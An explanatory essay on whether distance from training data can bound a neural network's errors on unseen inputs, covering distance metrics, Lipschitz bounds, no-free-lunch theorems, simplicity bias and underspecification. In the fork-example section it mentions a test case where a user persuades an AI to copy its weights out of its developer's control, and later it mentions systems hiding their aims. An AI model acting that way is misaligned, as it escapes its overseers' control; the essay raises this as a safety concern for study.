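# Whether distance from training data can bound neural network behaviour on unseen inputs

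## What would it mean for distance from training data to bound a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which engineers fit to examples. Once fitted, it produces an output for any input of the right format, including inputs unlike any of the examples. We might expect an input that nearly matches a checked example to get nearly the same output, so that serious errors should begin only at some distance from the examples. Researchers have made this idea precise in several ways, some of which yield theorems and some of which fail badly in experiments.

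The question matters for safety because people can check only finitely many cases. The developer of a chatbot or a driving system collects thousands or millions of situations, has people label the behaviour in each as harmful or harmless, trains the system against the harmful behaviour, and then releases it into situations that nobody has labelled. Any confidence about how it will behave there depends on an inference from the labelled cases, and distance from the training data is one possible basis for that inference.

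### Weights, labels and distributions

In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) write an image classifier as f(x, W), where x is the input and W is the set of adjustable numbers, called weights. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, x is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers (three colour values for each pixel) and the output is ten raw scores, or logits, one per class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 5.1, 3.2 and −1.7 become roughly 0.87, 0.13 and 0.001. The network's confidence is the highest probability, here 0.87. The simplest classifier multiplies x by a table of weights and adds a constant. A neural network stacks many such steps, with a simple non-linear operation between them, and the intermediate results are its internal representations, or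 features.

To train a network, engineers gather labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the outputs that people assigned to them (CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing). They choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the network is on one example, and run an optimisation procedure that changes the weights W until the average loss is small. The wanted function is the one people would like the network to compute, and they know its value only at the labelled examples. Training pushes the network towards the wanted function at those examples. Everywhere else, the network's outputs follow from its architecture and from how the optimisation happened to run.

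Learning theory also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution over inputs and labels, called the training distribution (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022, *Probabilistically Robust Learning*). This assumption lets us use an average over the sample to estimate an average over the whole distribution. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution. It is "near" if it still resembles the training data, as a dog does for a network that has seen only cats and trucks, and "far" if it plainly does not. The shift may change how inputs look without changing their correct labels, or it may introduce a class for which the network has no label.

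These definitions are less precise than they look. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. Someone has to choose the brightness at which the images count as out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues also cite a result of Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images (inside their convex hull). Under a strict geometric definition, then, only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

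### Distance in which sense?

"Far from the training data" can refer to at least three quantities. Input distance compares two raw inputs, for instance by the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. Feature distance compares the representations that a network computes for them. Distribution distance compares two populations of inputs, so it doesn't measure how far a single input is from the training data.

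A row of eight pixels, alternately black (0) and white (1), shows how these distances differ. Shifting the row by one pixel swaps black and white, so all eight values change by 1 and the Euclidean distance from the original is √8, about 2.83. A plain grey row, with every pixel at 0.5, is only √2, about 1.41, from the original. By input distance, the grey row is twice as close to the original as the shifted copy is, although a person sees the same stripes in the shifted copy and none in the grey row. If a network computes a single feature, the number of places where brightness changes, both striped rows score 7 and the grey row scores 0, so the feature distance between the striped rows is zero. Distribution distance depends on what else is in the collection. If half the training rows begin with black and half with white, shifting every row swaps the halves and leaves the distribution unchanged.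 If they all begin with black, the same shift moves the distribution a long way.

In real photographs, too, very different changes can have the same pixel distance. The Stanford lecture shows a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by exactly the same Euclidean distance as adding random noise that leaves the goldfinch in place.

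Feature distance often does better. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested measures of image similarity against human judgements after shifting the reference images by a few pixels, reasonably assuming that the shift would barely change those judgements. After a two-pixel shift, the scores of two measures that compare corresponding places in the images fell by more than 7 percentage points on the task of picking which of two images is closer to a third. The scores of measures built on deep networks barely fell on that task, though some fell noticeably on a second one. But *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) gives a case in which a one-pixel shift reversed the result from LPIPS, a widely used feature-based measure.

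Features have a worse weakness, because training rewards only the distinctions that help predict the labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Since nothing in training had required the network to tell dogs from cats, its features for the two overlapped heavily, which put the dogs close to the training data. A detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing.

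Distances between distributions also have problems. One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It depends on a distance between individual inputs, so if that is pixel distance, it has the same faults. It is also very hard to estimate. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) drew pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so the true distance was zero. Even with 10,000 points per sample, the estimate was far from zero, and by extrapolation, reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points.

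Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that matches human judgement is as hard as the original classification task. A distance is aligned if every input lies closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Given such a distance, a classifier could store one labelled example per class, give each new input the label of its nearest stored example, and never make an error. Anyone who could build the distance would therefore have solved the task already and would have little need of a bound. In practice developers use an imperfect metric, and a theorem about that metric is subject to the same imperfections.

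### Three kinds of bound

In its most direct form, the hoped-for result is a ceiling on error that depends on distance. Write d(x) for the distance from a new input x to the nearest training input, f for the network and g for the wanted function. The claim is then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ B(d(x)),

where B grows as d(x) grows. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) calls an uncertainty estimate with this property distance-aware. The construction there considers every function in some admissible class that fits the data to within a tolerance, and takes the largest deviation from the network that any of them allows. Nearly all the weight rests on the choice of admissible class, such as functions with a limited Lipschitz constant (a cap on how steeply the output can change).

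This is a worst-case bound, since it covers every input at a given distance. Limits on the average error and on the probability of a large error are weaker, but are often called bounds too. Suppose a network recommends drug doses and is exactly right for all patients except one in 10,000, for whom it recommends 1,000 milligrams too much. Its average error is 0.1 milligrams, which sounds harmless. The probability of an error above 10 milligrams is 0.0001. The worst-case error is 1,000 milligrams, and only this figure would alert a reader to the possible overdose. In safety terms, a harm rate is a probability bound, while exclusion, the claim that no input in a stated set produces a harmful output, is a worst-case bound.

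Robey and colleagues compare three training methods. Ordinary training minimises average loss over the distribution. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each example with the largest loss at any permitted alteration of it, then averages those maxima. Their own method lies between the two and tolerates failure on a small share ρ of the alterations around each example. Adversarial training considers the worst case within each example's neighbourhood of permitted alterations, but it still averages over examples, so a network can score well even if some examples have no protection.

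*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) ties the worst-case question, whether any input within this distance fails, to security, where an attacker will look for such an input. It ties the probabilistic question, what share of inputs within this distance fail, to reliability in benign conditions. Zhao argues that in those conditions it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level, and that requiring zero risk is often unnecessary. Robey and colleagues add that worst-case training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it makes the network accommodate rare alterations that few users would meet. This case for the probabilistic approach is fair as long as the inputs arise by chance. The approach also needs a stated distribution, and a probability measured under one distribution can be badly wrong under another. Even a failure probability of exactly zero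 doesn't rule out failing inputs, because in a continuous space a non-empty set of points can have probability zero.

### Stable, correct, noticed

Papers on robustness and on unfamiliar inputs tend to defend one of three claims, and readers can easily think they defend all three. The first is that a network is stable at an input, meaning its output stays the same for every input within some distance. The second is that the network is correct there, meaning its output matches that of the intended function. The third is that a detector attached to the network flags the input if it is unfamiliar.

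A classifier can be stable without being correct, as one that labels everything "cat" is. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make this point about certificates, which are proofs that no alteration below a given size can change a prediction. Where a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a network that provably labelled 87% of test images correctly and kept those labels as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then redrew digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The network's label matched the human readers' on 60% of the images produced by an automated method and on 12% of those made by hand. The proof was valid, but it fixed the label in a region where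 the correct label varied, and it provided no way to detect that the altered digits were unusual.

A network can also classify an input correctly without being stable around it. The work on shift-tolerant metrics cites Azulay and Weiss's finding that moving an image by one pixel can change a classifier's top class, so a correct answer on the original image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the shifted one. How familiar an input is also doesn't determine whether the network classifies it correctly. In the brightness experiment, the network still recognised a cat at the harshest setting, where a strict detector would have rejected the correct answer, but it misclassified a frog in an unaltered test image.

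Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They simulated one, using the known origin of each image, across 27 unfamiliar datasets and two network designs. Even in the most favourable case, where the unfamiliar images belonged to entirely new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. The rest were mistakes on familiar images, which a perfect detector of unfamiliarity lets through by design. The exact figure depends on the networks and the mixture of images, and a more accurate classifier would make fewer such mistakes, but no improvement to the detector could remove them. Flagging an unfamiliar input also does not make the network's output on it more stable.

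The opposite failure, in which an unfamiliar input goes unnoticed, can occur in ordinary circumstances. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share whatever features separate the two animals. An ordinary network has no built-in way to decline to answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how it extends the last piece of its fitted function into regions where no data constrained it.

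### The fork with six tines

All of this treats distance as a single number, which may be the most misleading simplification. In an example from Seth Herd's post *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a network learns to recognise forks from images of forks with three to five tines, in various materials, angles and lighting. Herd draws the training data as an island. A new fork of similar design, seen from a familiar angle, is near the shore, while a two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is far out at sea.

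Other cases lie in between. If the training set contained only three-tined and five-tined forks, a four-tined fork would be in a lake, because training data surround it but it has no close neighbour in number of tines. A network that had learned what makes something a fork would still recognise it. A six-tined fork would be in a bay, because it falls outside the training range only in its number of tines and is well within it in material, shape, angle and lighting. Herd expects networks to get such cases wrong quite often, and people might also hesitate over whether to call it a fork.

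A distance metric that adds up differences over all properties will place the six-tined fork close to the training data, because it differs from a five-tined neighbour only by one tine. The same metric will place an ordinary four-tined fork much further away if it has an odd handle, a new colour and new lighting. If the number of tines matters most, this ranking is backwards. To correct it, someone has to know in advance which properties matter and weight them accordingly, but much of the network's task was to learn which properties matter.

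Herd is concerned about training meant to make AI systems behave well, because the harmless examples are mostly small tasks, unlike the decisions that matter most. In one of the post's test cases, a user argues persuasively that the system should copy its own weights out of its developer's control. Such a conversation could resemble thousands of harmless ones in vocabulary, length and tone, but the consequences of the system agreeing would be outside the range of theirs. Herd proposes broadening the training set along the dimensions that matter, but cautions that nobody knows how much this would help.

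One commenter on the post had been asking researchers for a couple of years how to tell what is in or out of distribution for a language model, whose inputs are sequences of tokens with no natural ordering, and had found no good answer. Herd replied, "I don't know, and I don't think anyone else does either". The same commenter doubted that broadening could go far, since covering even slightly more of so large a space would make the examples many orders of magnitude sparser. Another commenter objected to the map because language models work with thousands of dimensions, where a short walk in a random direction from the middle of the bay almost never leads back to land.

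## Do labelled examples alone fix what a network does elsewhere?

They do not, and the proof takes a few lines. Take any network f built from ReLU units, which compute a very common non-linear operation: relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the inputs have d coordinates. Choose a point c with no labelled example within distance w, where distance means the sum of the coordinate differences, and define a second network

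h(x) = f(x) + H · relu(1 − Σ|x_j − c_j| / w).

At every labelled example the sum is at least w, so the ReLU's input is zero or negative, the ReLU returns 0, and h equals f. At c the sum is 0, the ReLU returns 1, and h exceeds f by H, which can be any number. The addition also needs few units. Since |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z), the d absolute values take 2d units and the outer ReLU takes one more. A deep network also needs one unit in each later layer to carry the result to the output. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 coordinates, 2d + 1 is 6,145.

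Suppose the labelled inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correct output for each is the input itself, and f(x) = x. Adding a bump with c = 2.5, w = 0.5 and H = 100 leaves h(2) = 2 and h(3) = 3 unchanged, but makes h(2.25) = 52.25 and h(2.5) = 102.5. A new label at 2.5 would expose this bump, but not one of the same height centred on 2.25 with w = 0.25. The narrower bump rises by 100 over half the distance, so it adds a slope of 400 instead of 200. In general the added slope is H/w, so a limit on slope would also limit the bump.

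More training on the same examples would not remove the bump. If every example lies strictly further than w from c, the outer ReLU is off at all of them, so small changes to the bump's weights don't affect the loss, and training on that loss leaves those weights unchanged. A penalty on large weights would shrink the bump, but the penalty is an extra assumption that doesn't come from the labels. Held-out test examples don't help either, because c can be chosen further than w from them too. If f is a harm score and people have marked every labelled case "harmless", a large enough H makes the output at c harmful without changing any of those verdicts. A finite set of harmless verdicts therefore never entails exclusion by itself, unless it covers every possible input.

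The construction shows that such a network exists. It gives no reason to think that training would produce one.

### Averaging over every possible function

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to close that gap. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. After someone tastes six of the eight kinds, four functions still fit the results. Whatever a classifier predicts for the two untasted kinds, it gets both right under one of these functions, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last, so its error on those kinds, averaged over the four functions, is exactly ½.

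More generally, for any finite set of inputs with two possible labels, and any training set that leaves some inputs out, every learning algorithm has an average error rate of ½ on the left-out inputs. This average gives equal weight to every possible target function. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation (choosing the model that does best on held-out data) has no more formal justification than choosing the model that does worst.

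Under this average, distance doesn't help predict whether an untasted bowl is tasty. Such a bowl is tasty under exactly half of the remaining functions, whether it differs from a tasty bowl only in smell or in every feature.

The theorem depends entirely on the equal weighting, however. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the criticism that this weighting describes a universe in which learning is impossible by definition, and they argue that Wolpert never justified it. They keep a weaker statement, which needs no averaging, that any algorithm whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Wolpert's later restatement, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), emphasises that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely the functions it favours match the target functions that occur in the world. The theorem does not rule out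 neural networks being well matched to our world.

### A sine wave and its double

We can drop the averaging altogether and still have trouble with just two well-behaved functions. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compared sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

Between −π and π, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the sine and the polynomial is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the size of the sine. Outside that range, the gap grows quickly. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9, and at 3π the polynomial is about 796.

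Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on values of the sine function inside the window and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error, as a percentage of the function's average size, was 0.3% inside the window and 155.9% outside. They then trained the same architecture with sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, and the error was 0.3% both inside and outside. Since both networks had the same error inside the window, that error could not show which one would be accurate outside it.

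Beyond the training data, the raw network's output continued as a smooth curve that eventually levelled off, matching neither the sine nor the polynomial. When Aguilar and colleagues trained the network on the polynomial instead, it failed to match that too, with an error of 100.5%.

The successful version depends on measuring distance in the features (sin x, cos x) instead of in x. The point x = 2π + 1 lies well outside the window, but its features are the same as those at x = 1. Its feature distance to the training data is therefore zero, and the network gives the same output at both points. That output is right if the true function is periodic, but would be off by 99.8% if the true function were the polynomial. The labels don't show which function is true, so the people who chose the features had to supply that knowledge.

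A theorem underlies the experiment but covers less than the experiment might suggest. Suppose the labels carry random noise of standard deviation σ, and two candidate functions differ by a typical amount ε inside the window. Any method that chooses between them from n examples in the window is right, in the worse of the two cases, with probability at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.0016, σ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, this limit is 60%. With a million examples it is practically 100%, so the theorem no longer gives a useful limit. The sine data had no noise, so it was possible in principle to distinguish these two candidates from the labels.

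The ambiguity persisted in practice. Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four sets of features, and got the periodic ones in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. When they validated on a thin strip just outside the window, they got the periodic features every time. Labels from outside the window are clearly valuable, but they only help choose among the candidates specified, and other functions can still diverge beyond the new labels.

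### Training does not choose at random

One objection is that these arguments count or construct functions but don't establish which ones training would find. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a network with a sufficiently negative output bias answers "no" to every input, whatever most of its other weights are, while an irregular pattern of answers requires many weights to be precisely balanced against each other.

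Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this case in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). They gave networks random weights, with no training, and recorded which Boolean function (a rule that turns a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1) each network computed. With seven input bits there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so a uniform draw would essentially never produce the one that always answers 0. Random networks produce simple functions like it often. The probability P(f) of drawing a function f obeyed a ceiling of the form

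P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) − b),

where K(f) measures the function's complexity, roughly the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The ceiling falls exponentially as complexity grows.

This bias towards simple functions makes the bump much less likely. To make one in CIFAR-10's input space by the construction above, thousands of units must share a single centre, which random weights would hardly ever produce. The bias also explains why networks do so much better than the no-free-lunch average. As *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises the argument, real data tend to have short descriptions, so a preference for simple functions helps networks generalise. But *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) notes that the ceiling doesn't explain why networks are biased at all, only that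 any bias should be towards simplicity. Results for random weights also may not hold for trained ones. Even so, the number of bad functions alone doesn't show that training will probably find one, because some functions are much more likely than others.

### Where the data did pin the function down

Modular addition is the best worked case for the reply. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the task of predicting the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 is divided by p, where p is prime. With p = 7, the answer for 5 and 4 is 2. Researchers train a network on part of the table of sums and test it on the rest. Even at p = 7, with 34 of the 49 entries labelled, there are about 4.7 trillion ways to fill in the other 15, and only one of them matches addition. Experiments use larger primes, for which the number is far greater.

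Networks nevertheless learn addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer and found that it had placed the numbers on circles, using between three and eight frequencies. Adding numbers then amounts to adding turns around a circle. For p = 7, adding 5 and 4 means making 5/7 of a turn and then another 4/7. The total is 9/7, which ends at 2/7, so the answer is 2. For each possible answer, the network computes cosines that peak together when that answer is the correct remainder. It uses the same mechanism for every pair of numbers, whether or not the pair was labelled.

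Researchers have disagreed about whether networks with different architectures learn one such algorithm or two. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues revisit the dispute in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, but the dispute matters little here because either algorithm gives the same sums.

A network can generalise even where input distance is no guide to the correct answer, as this one did. The usual encoding gives each number its own position in a list, with a 1 there and 0s elsewhere, so 5 is exactly as far from 6 as from 90. The labelled pairs nearest to a new pair share one of its numbers, but none has the same correct answer, so a classifier that copied the nearest neighbour would always be wrong.

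Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* uses this case to argue about AI alignment. Simplicia, the more hopeful of its two characters, points out that a counting argument would equally predict that networks always overfit, since most functions that fit the training data generalise badly. They don't, and she sees no barrier in principle to learning decent behaviour from data much as networks have learned fluent English. Doomimir answers that messier tasks have no unique solution, and that the success with addition is "a fact about the training distribution, the test distribution, and the optimizer". Simplicia accepts that a network can learn the wrong thing from ambiguous training, as when a game agent learns to go right and not to fetch the coin that was always on the right. (They also argue about systems that hide their aims on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

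Simplicia has the stronger argument about counting, but Doomimir has the better case on how much the modular addition example shows about other tasks. In *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, the same kind of network, trained on a randomly generated operation, memorises its examples but does not generalise, because there is no pattern to find. Training on addition worked because addition suited the network's inductive bias. Researchers can confirm that it worked only because the addition table is finite and they can check every entry, which nobody can do for "behaves decently in conversation".

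A preference for simplicity can even work against the wanted function. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, unwanted solution with a complex, wanted one, using a result from Bayesian statistics. To a first approximation, the simple solution is the more probable of the two as long as

n·Δ < (λ_complex − λ_simple)·ln n,

where n is the number of examples, Δ is the extra loss per example that the simple solution incurs, and λ measures complexity. If Δ is 0.001 and the complexities differ by 10, the simple solution stays ahead until n reaches roughly 117,000. If the two fit the training distribution equally well, Δ is zero and more data of the same kind never reverses the preference. The result concerns Bayesian inference, and its application to ordinary training is a hypothesis. But it shows why "training finds the simplest function that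 fits" is reassuring only to someone who knows that the simplest function is the wanted one.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Researchers can test whether the labelled examples, together with the network's bias in how it fills the gaps between them, determine what it does elsewhere. They train the network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the labels and this bias were enough, the trained networks' predictions would match far from the data as well as near it.

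In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They were then tested on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did better on tests of this kind used syntax, while the others did something close to comparing which words appeared.

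In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. *facing failure to generalize*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports their result for 50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.001 on the usual test images and 0.024 on corrupted images that people could still recognise. A model's score on one set did not correlate with its score on the other.

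Yang and Park (2026) traced a cause in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without ever giving the coordinates. The final losses all fell within 5% of one another. Each model then learned a new task about angles, from examples in which all four cities lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. Median accuracy on new examples of that sort was 0.89. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across models. The models that failed on mixed examples had fitted the familiar ones just as well as the models that succeeded. Choosing models by loss barely helped, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss reached 0.30 on mixed examples.

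The difference came from the internal map of the cities. In a separate version of the set-up, Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into the network's internal representations, and mixed-region accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Copying its outputs did not improve their accuracy on mixed-region examples, but copying its internal representation raised it to 0.28 and 0.27. Two networks can therefore produce very similar outputs on the training distribution and still differ in the features that determine their behaviour elsewhere.

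Other evidence suggests more agreement between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found that 50 language-model training runs across five sizes were highly consistent, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds converged again late in training, while smaller ones never did. So scale may well reduce the problem. But the convergence was weaker for rare words than for common ones, so scale may help less on inputs that training hardly covers.

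Networks trained from different seeds can agree with one another and still be wrong. The sine networks whose only input was raw x had errors of 155.9% outside the window, with a standard deviation of just 4 points across three seeds.

Aguilar and colleagues also report a case in which outside knowledge removed most of the spread across seeds. They trained a classifier to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth, which had different staining. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, was 0.998 on the first three hospitals. On the fourth, it averaged 0.754 across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.059. When they kept the same labels but normalised the colours using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, the average rose to 0.984 and the standard deviation fell to 0.001.

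### From a bias to a bound

Because networks are biased towards simple functions, someone who has reason to think that the wanted function is simple in the same sense can reasonably expect a network to continue it correctly, and can rely on that where mistakes are tolerable. Quantifying this expectation requires stating a probability distribution over functions, and the resulting number is only as good as that distribution. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) uses such a distribution to define an algorithm's expected loss.

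Even a strong, precisely stated bias may do little to rule out bumps. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a function's probability halves with every extra bit in its description. Specifying one CIFAR-10 image as the centre of a bump takes 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, so a bump at that particular image is too improbable to matter in practice. But a bump could be centred on any of 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ images. Summing over all of them cancels the bits needed to specify the centre, so the probability of a bump somewhere depends only on the bits needed to describe its height, its width and the instruction to add it. That probability isn't zero, and though it could still be tiny, nobody knows its value for a real network.

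A bound requires a restriction that rules out some functions entirely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that embodies a bias, and that their guarantees hold relative to that model. Someone therefore has to state the restriction, prove that the trained network satisfies it, and give reasons to believe that the target function does too. For example, a proof that the network's slope never exceeds 10 would exclude the one-dimensional bump of height 100, regardless of how training arrived at the weights.

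## What assumptions turn distance into a proved bound?

Limits on slope are enough, provided they apply to both the network f and the wanted function g. Take a new input x and a labelled example a at distance d from it. The error at x is the gap between f(x) and g(x). We can also get from f(x) to g(x) in three steps, by way of f(a) and g(a), and by the triangle inequality the direct gap is never longer than the three steps together:

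|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(a)| + |f(a) − g(a)| + |g(a) − g(x)|.

The middle term is the network's error at the labelled example, which we can measure. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs, so the first term is at most L_f·d and the last is at most L_g·d. Therefore

error at x ≤ error at a + (L_f + L_g)·d.

If the error at a is 0.01, the constants are 5 and 2, and the distance is 0.1, the error at x is at most 0.01 + (5 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.71. At a distance of 1, the bound is 7.01. Every labelled example gives a valid bound, so we can use the smallest. The error can reach 0.71 if the network rises and the wanted function falls as steeply as their constants allow, so a tighter bound would need more labels or more assumptions.

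Engineers can compute an upper bound on L_f from the network's weights, or build the network to respect one, but they know g only at the labelled examples. Those examples give only a lower bound on L_g. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their correct outputs differ by 0.5, L_g is at least 5, but it could be larger because g could have a steep bump between the examples. An upper bound on L_g has to come from other knowledge. Physics may provide one for the temperature along a metal bar, but it is hard to say what would provide one for the right response in a conversation.

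### When the output is a verdict

The Lipschitz constant L_g does not exist for yes/no verdicts unless every input gets the same verdict, as Brau and colleagues note. If "harmless" is 0 and "harmful" is 1, two inputs 0.001 apart on opposite sides of the boundary differ by 1, which is a slope of 1,000. Closer pairs give steeper slopes without limit.

The usual assumption is that there is a gap between the classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. If harmful and harmless inputs are r-separated, any input in either class that is less than 2r from a labelled harmless example is also harmless.

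Separation can't hold for every possible input. Suppose we gradually fade a harmful picture into a harmless one. If every picture along the way is either harmful or harmless, the verdict must change somewhere, and pictures on either side of that change can be as close as we like. Separation therefore needs a gap containing only inputs that have no verdict or never occur. For this reason, Yang and colleagues define separation only for inputs that the data distribution can produce.

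They measured the separation in four image collections. Each distance below is the largest change in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Usual attack size in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
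| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pairs and two very noisy images. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) measured Euclidean distances in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They found that 95% of MNIST images were at least 4.06 from the nearest image with a different label, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images were at least 4.58 away.

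Separation guarantees that a good classifier exists, and Yang and colleagues give a formula for one. It scores each input by taking the distance to the nearest harmful input, subtracting the distance to the nearest harmless one, and dividing the result by 2r. On a line with a harmless input at 0 and a harmful one at 4, r is 2, and the score is 1 at 0, 0.5 at 1, and 0 at the midpoint. The slope never exceeds 1/r, and the sign is correct at every point less than r from an input in either class. Given the measurements in the table, these collections do not force a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attacks of the usual size.

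However, the formula uses the distance to every member of a class, including members that nobody has labelled, while the measurements cover only images in the collections. Tramèr and colleagues redrew digits, turning one into another with changes of at most 0.4 per pixel, although the closest differently labelled pair in MNIST's training set is 0.737 apart. The wide separation in MNIST therefore doesn't extend to all the digits people can read.

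Even if a suitable classifier exists, learning it may take an unrealistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that if the classes are 2δ apart, copying the label of the nearest training example gives 99% accuracy under attacks of size δ/2, given 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where d is the number of input coordinates and ⌈ ⌉ denotes rounding up. If CIFAR-10's classes really are 0.212 apart, as measured, then δ is 0.106 and the formula gives 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. The proof shows only that this many images are enough, so far fewer might also work.

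Prach and Lampert also construct a case in which no method can learn a robust classifier from few examples. For a training set of 50,000, the inputs need only 23 coordinates. Each of the first 22 is +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. A classifier that reads this coordinate is always right until an attacker sets it to zero. It must then use the other 22 coordinates, but the training set contains at most 1.2% of their combinations. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning algorithm scores below 51% under this attack. This average weights all rules equally, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, whereas real images presumably follow far more regular rules. Still, Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST and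 CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data seems to be part of the difficulty in practice too.

### A radius from the margin

A classifier's label jumps, but the logits behind it change continuously, so they can have a Lipschitz constant L. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses this to turn the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, into a certified radius in Euclidean distance:

radius = margin / (L·√2).

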